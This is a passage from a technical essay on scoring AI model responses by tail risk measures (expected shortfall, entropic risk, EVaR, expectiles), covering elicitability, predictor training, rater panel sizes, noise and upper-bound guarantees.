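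The formula gives the equivalent value for a known θ or α, so one can set the parameter by asking people for that value and solving for θ or α. For B, one would ask, "Four people out of 100 have a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 1. What loss, if all 100 had it, would be just as bad?" The score rises with θ, so a program can try values of θ until the score matches the answer. For ES, B's score is 1 + 0.36/(1 − α) as long as the tail holds at least four raters, and setting this equal to the answer gives α directly.

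| Equal loss judged as bad as B | θ | α for ES |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

The entropic measure and ES can rank responses differently even when both are fitted to the same answer. With an answer of 3 for B, A has a lower entropic risk than B (2.28 against 3.0) but a higher ES (3.11 against 3.0). To help choose between the measures, the developer can ask a second question about a response that gives half the raters a loss of 2 and half a loss of 4. Someone who answered 3 for B should answer about 3.2 if the entropic measure fits their judgment and 4 if ES does. Most people would probably answer closer to 3.2, since half the raters are fairly content. If the answers fit neither measure, the developer shouldn't force them into a single parameter.

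The question should also say whether the person answering might be one of the 100, because people may answer very differently behind the veil of ignorance than as outside observers.

People who find it hard to pick a value for θ or α can choose between pairs of responses instead. Anyone who prefers A to B needs θ above about 0.26 if they use the entropic measure, or α above 0.84 if they use ES. A second pair compares A with a response that infuriates only one rater, who gives a loss of 10, while the other 99 give a loss of 1. Anyone who prefers this response to A needs θ below about 0.51 or α below 0.97. Together, these two preferences put θ between about 0.26 and 0.51, or α between 0.84 and 0.97, and further pairs can narrow these ranges.

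Reasonable people will still choose different values, so it is better to report results over a range than at a single value. The points where the ranking changes are often more informative than a long table of scores. If readers know that A beats B when α is above 0.84, they can judge whether their own view of how much a minority of raters should count would change the decision. A value from a published decoder (a system that selects among candidate responses) is worth copying only if the rating scale and the judgment behind the value also apply to the new setting.

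### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) is a version of the entropic measure that has a tail level instead of a θ to set. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). In the present notation it is

EVaR = the lowest value, over all θ > 0, of [entropic measure at θ + (1/θ) × log(1/(1 − α))]

For each θ, the expression in square brackets is an upper limit on the mean loss of any group with a share of 1 − α, by the inequality given earlier for unnamed groups. EVaR is the lowest of these limits. (If no single θ attains it, EVaR is the value that the limits approach.)

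*Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) equivalently defines EVaR as the highest mean loss under any reweighting whose relative entropy is at most log(1/(1 − α)), which is 3.0 at α = 0.95. This shows why EVaR is never below ES. At that level, ES includes only reweightings that increase no rater's weight by a factor of more than 20. These have a relative entropy of at most log(20), which is also 3.0, so EVaR includes all of them and others too. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) notes that this entropy limit was chosen to relate EVaR to ES and VaR at the same level.

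At α = 0.95, EVaR is 4 for A, 9.74 for B and 8.2 for C, so it separates B from C, which ES scores equally. It is also coherent. If every loss doubles, the best θ halves and the score doubles, so EVaR, unlike the entropic measure, needs no rescaling. But the θ that produces the score depends on the response (0.74 for B), and EVaR lacks the entropic measure's consistency between groups.

Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, stress that EVaR is strictly monotone for all continuous distributions, so the score falls whenever some losses fall and none rise. VaR and ES lack this property. EVaR can also lack it on rating tables, because they contain many ties. If the share of raters at the highest loss is at least 1 − α, EVaR equals that loss. For example, A's score at α = 0.95 would stay at 4 even if the losses of its other 90 raters all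 fell from 2 to 0.

EVaR penalizes rare, large losses much more heavily than ES at the same α. At α = 0.80, EVaR is 3.73 for A and 7.20 for B, whereas ES ranks B slightly ahead. EVaR ranks A ahead at every α above about 0.12. Someone who considers B as bad as a loss of 3 for everyone needs α = 0.82 with ES but only about 0.20 with EVaR. Switching from ES to EVaR at the same α therefore makes the score far more sensitive to a few angry raters.

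EVaR also does not help with groups missing from the panel. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* shows that, at every level, EVaR is unaffected by losses in cases that have zero probability under the original distribution.

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of limit. Its measures cap how much any group's weight can grow, as ES does, and also limit the overall distance from the original weights. Loosening the distance limit gives ES, and loosening the cap gives the family of measures that includes EVaR. Using both limits gives a developer finer control over how far a score favours a small group, but also two parameters to justify.

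## Predicting the tail score of a response nobody has rated

A system that picks the best of several new responses, or trains a model on millions of them, cannot have 100 people rate each one. It needs a predictor, a model that estimates the score a response would have received from raters. Developers train predictors on responses that people have already rated, and the training method determines which statistic the predictor learns.

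### Matching the penalty to the statistic

A scoring function compares a prediction with one rating and returns a penalty that is lower for better predictions. Training adjusts the predictor until its average penalty is as low as possible. On B's ratings, average squared error is lowest at the mean, 1.36, and average absolute error is lowest at the median, 1. A developer who switches to absolute error to reduce the effect of outliers therefore gets a predictor whose output doesn't reflect the four furious raters.

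*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how misleading a mismatch can be. In a simulation of 100,000 days, three forecasters predicted a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the process gave the true expected value each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had a lower relative error (0.87 against 0.97).

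A scoring function is consistent for a statistic if the true value of that statistic always has the lowest expected penalty. It is strictly consistent if no other prediction does equally well. A statistic is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. Gneiting traces the idea of elicitability to Kent Osband's 1985 thesis and the term to a 2008 paper by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that a scoring function that is not consistent for the statistic can lead to badly wrong conclusions about which forecasts are good.

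### Penalties for VaR and the entropic measure

The usual penalty for VaR is the pinball loss. For a prediction x and a rating L, it is

penalty = α × (L − x) if L is above x, and (1 − α) × (x − L) otherwise

At α = 0.95, each point of underestimation is penalized 19 times as heavily as a point of overestimation. A slight increase in the prediction x reduces the penalty for raters above x and increases it for everyone else. The two effects balance when 95% of raters are at or below x, which makes x the 0.95 quantile. On B's ratings, the average penalty is 0.342 when x = 1 and 0.432 when x = 10.

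On C's ratings, the average is 0.342 for every prediction from the lower quantile, 1, to the upper quantile, 8.2, so training does not favor any value in that range over another. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) note in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that VaR is generally not elicitable when the quantile is not unique. On a rating table, the quantile is not unique whenever α × n is a whole number and the losses on either side of the cut differ.

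For the entropic measure, a squared error on exp(θ × loss) works:

penalty = (exp(θL) − exp(θx))²

The mean minimizes expected squared error, so the best value of exp(θx) is the mean of exp(θL). Taking the logarithm of that mean and dividing by θ gives the entropic measure. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) states the two general results behind this: the mean of any transformed quantity is elicitable, and so is any one-to-one transformation of an elicitable statistic.

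This penalty is correct but awkward to train on. At θ = 1, predicting the true score for B, 6.78, gives an average penalty of 18.6 million over its ratings. Predicting the mean, 1.36, gives 19.4 million, which is only 4% higher, so a predictor that misses the tail entirely does almost as well.

Gneiting lists another penalty for the mean of a positive quantity, based on the ratio of the outcome to the prediction. Applied to exp(θL), it becomes

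penalty = exp(θ(L − x)) − θ(L − x) − 1

On B's ratings, the penalty averages 5.42 when the prediction is the true score and 226 when it is the mean, so the mistake is much easier to detect. The penalty also depends only on the difference between L and x, so adding a point to every rating doesn't affect the training. A few ratings still strongly influence it, since a single loss of 10 produces a penalty of about 8,100 when the prediction is 1.

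### Why expected shortfall has no penalty of its own

No scoring function of this kind exists for ES. Two pools of raters are enough to prove this. We use α = 0.5, so ES is the mean loss of the worse-off half of each pool.

| | Pool one | Pool two | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a loss of 0 | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Share with a loss of 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Share with a loss of 4 | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
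| ES (α = 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

In pool one, half of the tail has a loss of 4 and half has a loss of 0, so the tail average is 2. In the mixture, a quarter of the tail has a loss of 4 and the rest has a loss of 2, so the average is 2.5.

If ES had a strictly consistent scoring function, the average penalty in each pool would be lowest at a prediction of 2. The mixture's average penalty for any prediction is halfway between the averages in the two pools, so it would also be lowest at 2. But the mixture's ES is 2.5, so no such function exists.

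Osband's general principle is that if two distributions share the same value of an elicitable statistic, every mixture of them has that value too. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, credit Weber (2006) with the first study of risk measures that have this property. Gneiting used a similar pair of pools to prove that ES lacks this property at every tail level. The figures above also arise at α = 0.95 if 2.5% of the losses in pool one are 4 and the rest are 0.

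By the same arithmetic, ES scores for subgroups can mislead readers, because the overall ES can be higher than every group's score. If a response has an ES of 2 among users in France and 2 among equally many users in Japan, its ES among all of them may be 2.5. It cannot be below 2, because the worst halves of the two groups together make up half of all the users, and the worst half overall is at least as badly off as any other half. In general, the overall ES is never below the average of the group scores, weighted by group size. A report that gives ES by group should therefore also give the overall figure, calculated from the individual ratings.

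By contrast, when all the groups have the same score on VaR or the entropic measure, the overall score is the same too. Suppose two groups each have a 95% VaR of 3. At least 95% of each group has a loss of 3 or less, so at least 95% of everyone does too. No lower number works for either group, so none works for both together. For the entropic measure, the result follows from the formula given earlier for combining group scores. When groups differ, the overall score on either measure lies between the lowest and highest group scores.

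### ES as the minimum of a quantile problem

ES is still closely related to an elicitable statistic. Rockafellar and Uryasev published the following formula in 2000:

ES = the lowest value, over all t, of [t + (mean of max(0, L − t)) / (1 − α)]

If t rises by a small amount, the first term rises by the same amount. The second term falls by that amount times the share of raters above t, divided by 1 − α. The two changes cancel when the share above t is 1 − α, so the expression is lowest when t is VaR. There, the expression equals the spreadsheet formula for ES from the first section.

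| t | Value for B (α = 0.95) | Value for C (α = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 8.2 | 9.64 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

C's column is flat from 1 to 8.2, the range in which its VaR is ambiguous.

The expression in square brackets equals the mean loss plus the average pinball penalty divided by 1 − α. For B, that is 1.36 + 0.342/0.05 = 8.2. ES is therefore the mean plus a multiple of the lowest average pinball penalty that any single prediction can achieve. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that variance has the same structure, because it is the lowest average squared error, achieved by predicting the mean. Neither variance nor ES is elicitable alone, but each is elicitable together with the statistic that achieves the minimum.

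### Predicting VaR and ES as a pair

Researchers already knew that variance, which is not elicitable on its own, can be computed from the mean loss and the mean squared loss, which are both elicitable. Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that a statistic that is not elicitable can be jointly elicitable with others only through such a conversion. Fissler and Ziegel disproved this by showing that VaR and ES are jointly elicitable, although no such conversion links them to elicitable statistics.

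Their result covers a large family of scoring functions. A convenient member for positive losses, with v as the prediction of VaR and e as the prediction of ES, is

penalty = [v + max(0, L − v) / (1 − α)] / e + log(e)

Averaged over raters, the square bracket becomes the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression with t = v. Since e is positive, the best v is VaR whatever e is. With that v, the bracket equals ES and the average penalty is ES/e + log(e), whose slope in e is (e − ES)/e². The slope is negative when e is below ES and positive when it is above, so the best e is ES. On B's ratings, the average penalty is 3.10 at the correct pair (1, 8.2) and 3.44 at (1, 4).

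The logarithm is defined only for a positive ES, so if every rater gives some responses a loss of 0, one can add 1 to every rating before training and subtract 1 from both predictions afterwards. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) suggests a version with exponentials that also works for negative values.

Ties are less of a problem here than when predicting VaR alone. On C's ratings, the predicted VaR could be anything from 1 to 8.2, but the best prediction of ES is still 8.2. An error in v can only raise e. If the predictor wrongly predicts a VaR of 5 for B, the best e is 9.0, the value in the table above.

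*Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)* (2017) trains forecasting models with a penalty from this family. The models specify how VaR and ES depend on past data but assume little about the rest of the distribution. A language model with two numerical outputs, one for VaR and one for ES, could be trained with the same penalty.

The choice of function within the family matters when the predictor is imperfect. The one above penalises relative errors, so predicting 1 when ES is 2 gets the same penalty as predicting 4 when ES is 8. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) compares forecasts across a class of valid functions instead of picking one.

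Emmer and colleagues describe a two-step alternative that first predicts VaR, then uses squared error to train a second model on the losses at or above it. They assume continuous losses. When losses are tied, averaging every loss at or above VaR can give the wrong value. For B, it gives the mean, 1.36, instead of 8.2.

A developer can also predict several quantiles at once by minimizing the sum of their pinball penalties. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) mentions the same approach for its own new measures. With 100 raters, the quantiles at 0.955, 0.965, 0.975, 0.985 and 0.995 are the five highest losses. For B these are 1, 10, 10, 10 and 10, and their average is the exact ES.

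### Expectiles

An expectile is a compromise between the mean and the worst loss. At level τ, it is the number x for which

τ × (mean of max(0, L − x)) = (1 − τ) × (mean of max(0, x − L))

A suitable penalty for predicting the tail score is squared error multiplied by τ when the rating is above the prediction and by 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.5, the score is the mean. At τ = 0.95, each point of loss above the score counts 19 times as much as a point below it, which gives scores of 3.36 for A, 4.98 for B and 4.60 for C.

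A formula from Emmer and colleagues makes the score easier to explain to a rater. For τ of at least 0.5, the expectile is the highest mean loss under any reweighting in which nobody counts more than τ/(1 − τ) times as much as anyone else. At τ = 0.95, a developer could tell raters, "The unhappiest of you may count up to 19 times as much as the happiest, but everyone counts." Because everyone counts, the expectile, unlike ES, improves whenever any rater's loss falls and nobody else's rises. A and B tie at 2.8 when the maximum ratio is 6 (τ = 0.857).

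Expectiles from τ = 0.5 upwards are both coherent and elicitable. Emmer and colleagues cite Johanna Ziegel's proof that no other coherent measure based only on the distribution of losses is elicitable. EVaR and Pinelis's squared-excess measure are coherent but are not expectiles, so they cannot have a penalty of their own either.

VaR, expectiles and the entropic measure also share a form. Each is the smallest number that, when subtracted from every loss, makes the average of some increasing function of the results acceptably low. The function is a step for VaR, a line with a kink at zero for the expectile, and an exponential for the entropic measure. Nolde and Ziegel report that, under weak conditions, every elicitable measure that is monotone and translation-invariant has this form.

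The main disadvantage of an expectile for ratings is that its level, τ, does not correspond to a share of raters. Under a bell curve, an expectile needs τ = 0.99855 to match VaR at 0.99. For B, it needs τ = 0.99 to match the ES of 8.2 at α = 0.95, so using τ = 0.95 instead gives a much milder score. Emmer and colleagues did not see enough reason to replace ES with expectiles in finance, partly because expectiles lack comonotonic additivity. This matters less for a single response, and an expectile is worth considering for a developer who wants one simple predictor that counts every rater.

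### When each training response has many ratings

A bank makes a forecast for tomorrow and then sees one loss, not the distribution it came from. This is partly why the missing scoring function led to a dispute over whether ES can be backtested. But if each response in the training set has 100 ratings, a developer can calculate each one's ES directly and train a predictor on the results with ordinary squared error. Gneiting's proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns penalties for one rating at a time.

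The difficulty returns when each response has few ratings. Suppose a training set contains many responses like B, which infuriate 4% of users, and five random people rate each one. The ES of five ratings at α = 0.95 is the worst of them, which is 10 for about 18% of the responses and 1 for the rest. The predictor therefore learns an average of 2.7 instead of the true ES of 8.2. The joint penalty avoids this bias and needs only one rating per response, since it combines evidence from similar responses. Few datasets have both many responses and many ratings per response. DICES, for example, covers only 350 conversations.

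Combining ratings from different responses can also make differences between the responses look like disagreement among raters. Suppose a predictor can't tell 25 responses apart, but every rater gives 24 of them a loss of 1 and the remaining one a loss of 10. The raters agree on every response, but the combined ratings have the same distribution as B's, so a predictor trained on the joint penalty learns an ES of 8.2 for all 25, whereas one trained on each response's own ES learns the average, 1.36.

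A high prediction from the joint method can therefore mean that a minority of raters will be angry, or that the predictor is uncertain whether all of them will be. Both are reasons for caution when choosing a response, but only the first supports a claim about an angry minority. The entropic penalties have the same ambiguity.

### Predicting the whole distribution

A developer can also train a model to predict the distribution of a response's ratings, and then calculate any measure from that prediction. Gneiting argues that forecasts should ideally be distributions. This approach requires no separate scoring function for ES, because the training penalty applies to the predicted distribution. Fang and colleagues sort recent reward models of this type into mean–variance models, ensembles and categorical models.

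Their own mean–variance model replaces the output layer of a language model with two small layers, one that predicts the mean and one that predicts the variance. It outperformed other reward models on four datasets in which annotators disagreed. But even with the exact mean and variance for B, its normal distribution gives an ES of 5.0 at α = 0.95 instead of 8.2.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training an ensemble of reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the share of functions that prefer one matches the share of annotators who do. The method needs no annotator identifiers. It adds one function at a time, training each on the errors the current ensemble still makes. The number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted mean squared error in the shares.

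That accuracy target is too loose for small minorities. Leaving out a group of 4% changes each share by at most 0.04, which adds at most 0.0016 to the squared error, so an ensemble can look very accurate without representing B's furious raters. Halpern and colleagues also prove that one can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping the shares fairly accurate. They regard this as protection against extreme views, but a tail score may depend on the removed functions. The method also matches only the order of preferences, so it does not learn how large anyone's loss is.

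Categorical models suit tail scores best. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, such a model predicts the share of raters who will choose each of the 11 values. The penalty for each rating is minus the logarithm of the share the model predicted for it, and the expected penalty is lowest when the predicted shares match the true ones. The model assumes no particular shape for the distribution, so it can represent 4% of raters choosing 10 and everyone else choosing 1. Coarser labels lose some of this advantage, because a model with only "good", "normal" and "bad" cannot separate mild annoyance from fury if both count as "bad".

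However, training only weakly penalizes errors about a small group. If the model predicts that 3% of raters will give B a 10 when the true share is 4%, the average penalty rises only from 0.168 to 0.170, but the predicted ES at α = 0.95 falls from 8.2 to 6.4.

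## Estimating a tail score from a limited number of raters

A panel of real people can also misrepresent the size of a small group by chance. Suppose that 4% of all users would give B a loss of 10 and the rest a loss of 1, and that a developer draws 100 users at random as raters. The share of raters who give B a loss of 10 typically differs from 4% by about two percentage points.

### Whether the panel includes the minority

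If a group makes up a share s of users, a random panel of n raters contains nobody from it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 4% minority, that probability is 82% with 5 raters, 44% with 20 and 1.7% with 100. A developer who wants a 95% chance of including at least one member of that minority needs 74 raters. The required number is roughly 3 divided by s, so a 1% minority requires about 300 raters.

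The table shows the average score that B would get over many random panels.

| Raters | Chance of no furious rater | Average ES (α = 0.95) | Average entropic measure (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 44% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 400 | about 0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| All users | 0 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

Both scores are too low on average, and the error is large in small panels. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for ES takes the lowest value of an expression over all thresholds t. At any fixed t, the expression is right on average across panels. But the formula picks the t that gives the lowest value for each panel, so the average of those values is at or below the true ES. The entropic measure is too low because the logarithm shrinks overestimates more than underestimates. Sadana and colleagues call this an optimistic bias.

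ES varies much more from panel to panel than these averages suggest. With 100 raters, B's ES is 10 on 37% of panels, 8.2 on 20%, and 6.4 or lower on the remaining 43%. If A has the same number of raters as B, B wrongly beats A on ES 82% of the time with 5 raters each, 44% with 20 and about 9% with 100.

When the tail holds at most one rater, ES equals the worst rating, whatever the tail level. With five raters, every α from 0.8 upwards gives the same score, so setting α at 0.99 to protect a 1% minority has no more effect than setting it at 0.8. The entropic measure has no cut-off, but its score also depends on the panel's size. If exactly one of n raters is furious, the score is about 10 − log(n)/θ. At θ = 1 that is 8.4 with 5 raters, 7.0 with 20 and 5.4 with 100, so scores from panels of different sizes are not comparable. If nobody on the panel is furious, both measures give B a score of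 1, whatever the parameter.

### Dividing a budget between items and raters

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings could have 10 people rate each of 100 responses, or 100 people rate each of 10. Several studies have looked for the best split between raters and responses, mostly by simulation.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted simulated ratings to seven datasets, including one with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They compared a near-perfect simulated model with a slightly distorted copy and checked whether a significance test could tell the two apart. For many common metrics, 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error as the metric, the test needed at least 25 raters per item. For a fixed budget, as many as 100 raters per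 item could be worthwhile. But when the metric was the number of items on which each model wins, it was better to add items than raters, because a small change in an item's average rarely changes the winner.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". On each of five datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one metric, nearly always with more than 10 raters per item. Extra raters helped most for metrics that depend on the full distribution of labels, as a tail score does, rather than only on the majority label.

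Both simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, the same person rates many items and may be harsh on all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by resampling the DICES safety data in two ways. One drew new raters for each conversation, and the other kept each sampled rater's answers to all the conversations together. With 1,000 ratings, keeping raters' answers together raised the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100 when the metric was the average gap between label distributions, which reduced the number of conversations from 25 to 10. The true optimum may be higher, since 100 was the largest number they tried. When the metric was accuracy against the majority label, the best number of raters stayed at 40.

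A study of machine translation reached the opposite conclusion. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, with three professional translators rating each document. They used these ratings to simulate smaller studies and measured how often a repeat study reproduced every significant difference between translation systems. Rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

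A standard formula goes a long way towards reconciling these results. If the same K people rate all N items, the error variance of the overall average is

item variance / N + rater variance / K + noise variance / (N × K)

With a fixed budget, the last term is constant. If raters have no lasting differences, the middle term is zero and one rater per item is best. Otherwise the best K is the square root of (budget × rater variance / item variance), which is about 32 raters on 32 items when the budget is 1,000 and the two variances are equal. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their mean scores and had the same rater grade every system's translation of a document. A harsh rater therefore lowered every system's score alike, and most of the rater term cancelled. In the English–German data, this grouping roughly doubled the stability of the rankings compared with assigning translations freely.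 Having the same people rate A, B and C is worth doing for tail scores too.

None of these studies estimated a tail score across raters. For a tail score, the number of different people matters more than the formula suggests. If 20 people each rate 50 responses, there is a 44% chance that none of the 20 people belongs to the 4% minority, and adding responses doesn't reduce that chance. If 100 people each rate 10 responses, the chance is 1.7%.

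Recruiting new people for every response would reach more of the population, but differences between panels could be mistaken for differences between responses. The toxicity comments came in batches of 20, each with its own five raters. When Pandita and colleagues took the batches into account, the number of ratings needed to compare two models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

### One mistaken rating

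Small panels also give each mistake more weight. Suppose one of A's 90 contented raters enters 10 instead of 2.

| Measure | A as rated | A with one mistaken 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.20 | 2.28 |
| VaR (α = 0.95) | 4 | 4 |
| ES (α = 0.95) | 4 | 5.2 |
| Entropic measure (θ = 1) | 2.49 | 5.45 |

The entropic score more than doubles, which puts A behind C at 5.22. On ES, A still beats both B and C.

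A larger panel reduces the effect of one mistaken rating, but not of a constant error rate. If 1% of all ratings are mistaken 10s, they make up a fifth of the worst 5%. If 5% are mistaken 10s, they fill the whole tail, and every response has an ES of 10. Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of the raters from the DICES data.

### Robustness against subadditivity

*Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) shows that this sensitivity is hard to avoid in a coherent measure. The paper calls an estimate robust if a small change in the distribution of losses changes it only slightly. In one example, a bank's portfolio has 1,000 loss scenarios, with a VaR of $8.9 million and an ES of $9.3 million at the 99% level. The tail holds ten scenarios, so adding one $20 million loss raises ES by about 12%. A larger loss would raise ES further, without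 limit, but the effect on VaR is bounded.

Their general argument covers weighted averages of quantiles, which include VaR and ES. Such a measure is subadditive only if the weights never decrease towards the worst losses. But it is robust only if the most extreme quantiles have no weight, since a single observation can move them arbitrarily far. No measure in this family can therefore be both subadditive and robust.

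One proposal is to average the quantiles over a range that excludes the worst losses. With 100 raters, an average over levels from 0.94 to 0.99 leaves out the highest rating. A then scores 4 with or without the mistake, and B scores 6.4. The drawback is that the average also ignores the rating of one sincerely furious rater in 100.

Wang's *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation* lists Steven Kou, Xianhua Peng and Chris Heyde, along with Cont and colleagues, among those who argue that VaR is robust and ES is not. Kou, Peng and Heyde proposed median shortfall, which replaces the mean of the tail with its median. At α = 0.95, the median of the worst 5% is the 0.975 quantile, so median shortfall is VaR at a higher level. With 100 raters, it is the third-worst rating, which is 4 for A, 10 for B and 8.2 for C. It therefore reflects B's furious raters and is unaffected by the mistaken 10 in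 A. But it gives a score of 1 to a response that infuriates only two raters, and it has VaR's other faults, including the failure of subadditivity and the quota that an optimiser can fill.

One reply to the robustness argument is that the conflict depends on losses having no upper limit. *Robustness regions for measures of risk aggregation* shows that convex measures are robust on restricted sets of distributions, such as those with a bounded second moment. Ratings from 0 to 10 always meet that condition, and one rating can change ES at 0.95 by at most 2 points with 100 raters and 0.5 with 400. The entropic measure is also continuous on a bounded scale, but the mistaken 10 in A shows that one rating can still change it a lot at θ = 1.

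The other reply concerns what happens when a system optimises the score. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) finds that, for a broad class of problems, minimising VaR leads to choices that are not robust, while minimising convex measures such as ES generally leads to robust ones. In the earlier example of bolder wording, minimising VaR led to exactly five furious raters, so missing one more in the count would raise VaR from 2.75 to 10. Minimising ES led to the mild wording, where one unexpected 10 raises ES only from 3 to 4.4.

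When a score will be used to guide training or selection, the second reply matters more, so keeping ES and screening out bad ratings is better than switching to VaR.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some wrong ratings are deliberate. If raters know that responses are chosen by a tail score, a mildly annoyed rater has a reason to enter 10. When one of A's ten dissatisfied raters changes a 4 to a 10, the mean rises by 0.06 and ES by 1.2.

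A has a lower, and therefore better, ES than B (4 against 8.2). Four contented raters who want B to win can reverse that ranking by each giving A a 10, which raises A's ES to 8.8. Four are also enough on the entropic measure at θ = 1. B leads on the mean, and ten raters would need to give B a false 10 to reverse that ranking. VaR resists a single error but is the easiest of these measures to manipulate. Two false 10s for B bring its number of high ratings to six and raise its VaR from 1 to 10, which puts it behind A.

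Paid raters with no stake in the outcome have little reason to exaggerate their ratings. Users whose feedback shapes a product they rely on have more reason to, and an organised group could do it easily. Limiting how many 10s each person may give would curb exaggeration, but it would also stop people whom the model really does fail every time from reporting it. It is safer to keep raters from knowing which responses are being compared and to check extreme ratings against behaviour, such as whether the person stops using the product.

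### Separating noise from disagreement

Even honest and careful people give slightly different ratings from one day to the next, and this noise adds a tail to the ratings even when users agree. Suppose every user's settled loss for a response is 3, but their ratings vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. ES at 0.95 is then about 5.1. Adding raters doesn't fix this, because the score converges to 5.1 instead of 3.

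Having each person rate the same response twice can separate noise from real differences of opinion. If the errors in a person's two ratings are independent, the covariance between first and second ratings across people equals the variance of their settled opinions, and the rest of the variance in ratings is noise. Saravanan and colleagues use the same idea for pairwise choices.

Asking only the people in the tail to rate again is enough to bound the panel's settled ES. Their first ratings give the usual ES, which overestimates the settled ES on average because it selects for people whose errors happened to be large and positive. Their second ratings weren't used to choose the tail, so they avoid this bias. But the mean of the second ratings is too low on average, since noise may have put some of the wrong people in the tail, and no group of that size can have a higher settled average than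 the true worst-off group. So if errors are independent and average zero, the panel's settled ES lies between the values these two means would average over many repetitions.

In the panel with the mistaken rating for A, the five worst ratings average 5.2. When those five raters are asked again, the person who slipped enters 2 and the other four enter 4, so the average falls to 3.6, compared with an ES of 4 without the mistake. B's average stays at 8.2 if its four furious raters enter 10 again and the fifth enters 1 again. With 100 raters, the check adds only five ratings per response. It does not catch people who remember their first answer or who exaggerate both times.

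Most disagreement between raters probably isn't noise. Homan and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes it mainly to differences in perspective or to ambiguous items. Riley and colleagues inspected their translators' ratings and concluded that the differences came mostly from harshness, since some translators rated errors as major that others rated as minor. But these translators were trained professionals, and even a little noise can matter in the tail.

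### Putting an upper limit on the score

A sample score is of little use unless the reader knows how far it could be from the true one. Suppose 100 randomly chosen raters all give a response a 1. Up to 3.0% of users could still be furious. If the share were larger, the panel would have included at least one of them more than 95% of the time. If that 3.0% would give a 10, the true ES is 6.3.

For A, whose highest rating is 4, the same calculation allows for 3.0% of users giving a 10. This puts the upper limit for ES at 7.5, compared with 4 in the sample. If 500 raters had all given a 4 or less, the limit would be 4.7, and with 1,000 it would be 4.4.

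*Quantile Risk Control* turns this reasoning into a general method that uses every observation:

1. Sort the n observed losses. The share of the population at or below each one is unknown, but for continuous losses the probabilities of its possible values depend only on n and the loss's position in the order.
2. Use those probabilities to set a minimum for each share, so that all n minimums hold together with 95% probability.
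3. Build the worst distribution that respects the minimums, in which everyone not accounted for has the highest possible loss.
4. Compute ES, VaR or the mean from that distribution. The result is an upper limit on the true value.

The guarantee holds for any sample size and any shape of distribution, provided the observations are independent draws from the population of interest. One worst-case distribution gives valid limits for all the measures at once, so a developer can switch from VaR to ES afterwards. A developer who compares m options has to divide the permitted 5% error by m. With 20 candidate responses and 100 raters each, that correction alone raises every ES limit at 0.95 to 10.

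The choice of minimums in the second step greatly affects the ES limit. An older approach subtracts the same margin from every observed share. With 100 raters the margin is 12 percentage points, so the approach must assume that 12% of users have the highest loss, which again gives an ES limit of 10 for every response. It needs 600 raters to give a lower limit. *Quantile Risk Control* uses the Berk-Jones statistic, which allows a smaller margin in the tails, and a truncated version that ignores low losses because they don't affect ES.

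The method measures the tail across data examples. In one experiment, the researchers used 500 images to choose among 500 settings of an image-labelling system, with losses from 0 to 1 and ES at 0.9. The resulting upper limits on ES were loose. The truncated version gave the lowest, 0.419, which was about twice the actual value of 0.207 on new images. The untruncated version gave 0.453, and a version with the same margin everywhere gave 0.971. The limits were safe, however, since none fell below the true ES in 1,000 trials, although the method permits 50 such failures.

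### Guarantees for language models

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies these limits to choosing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The method computes a limit for each candidate prompt and discards any whose limit exceeds a chosen threshold. The developer then picks the most helpful of the rest.

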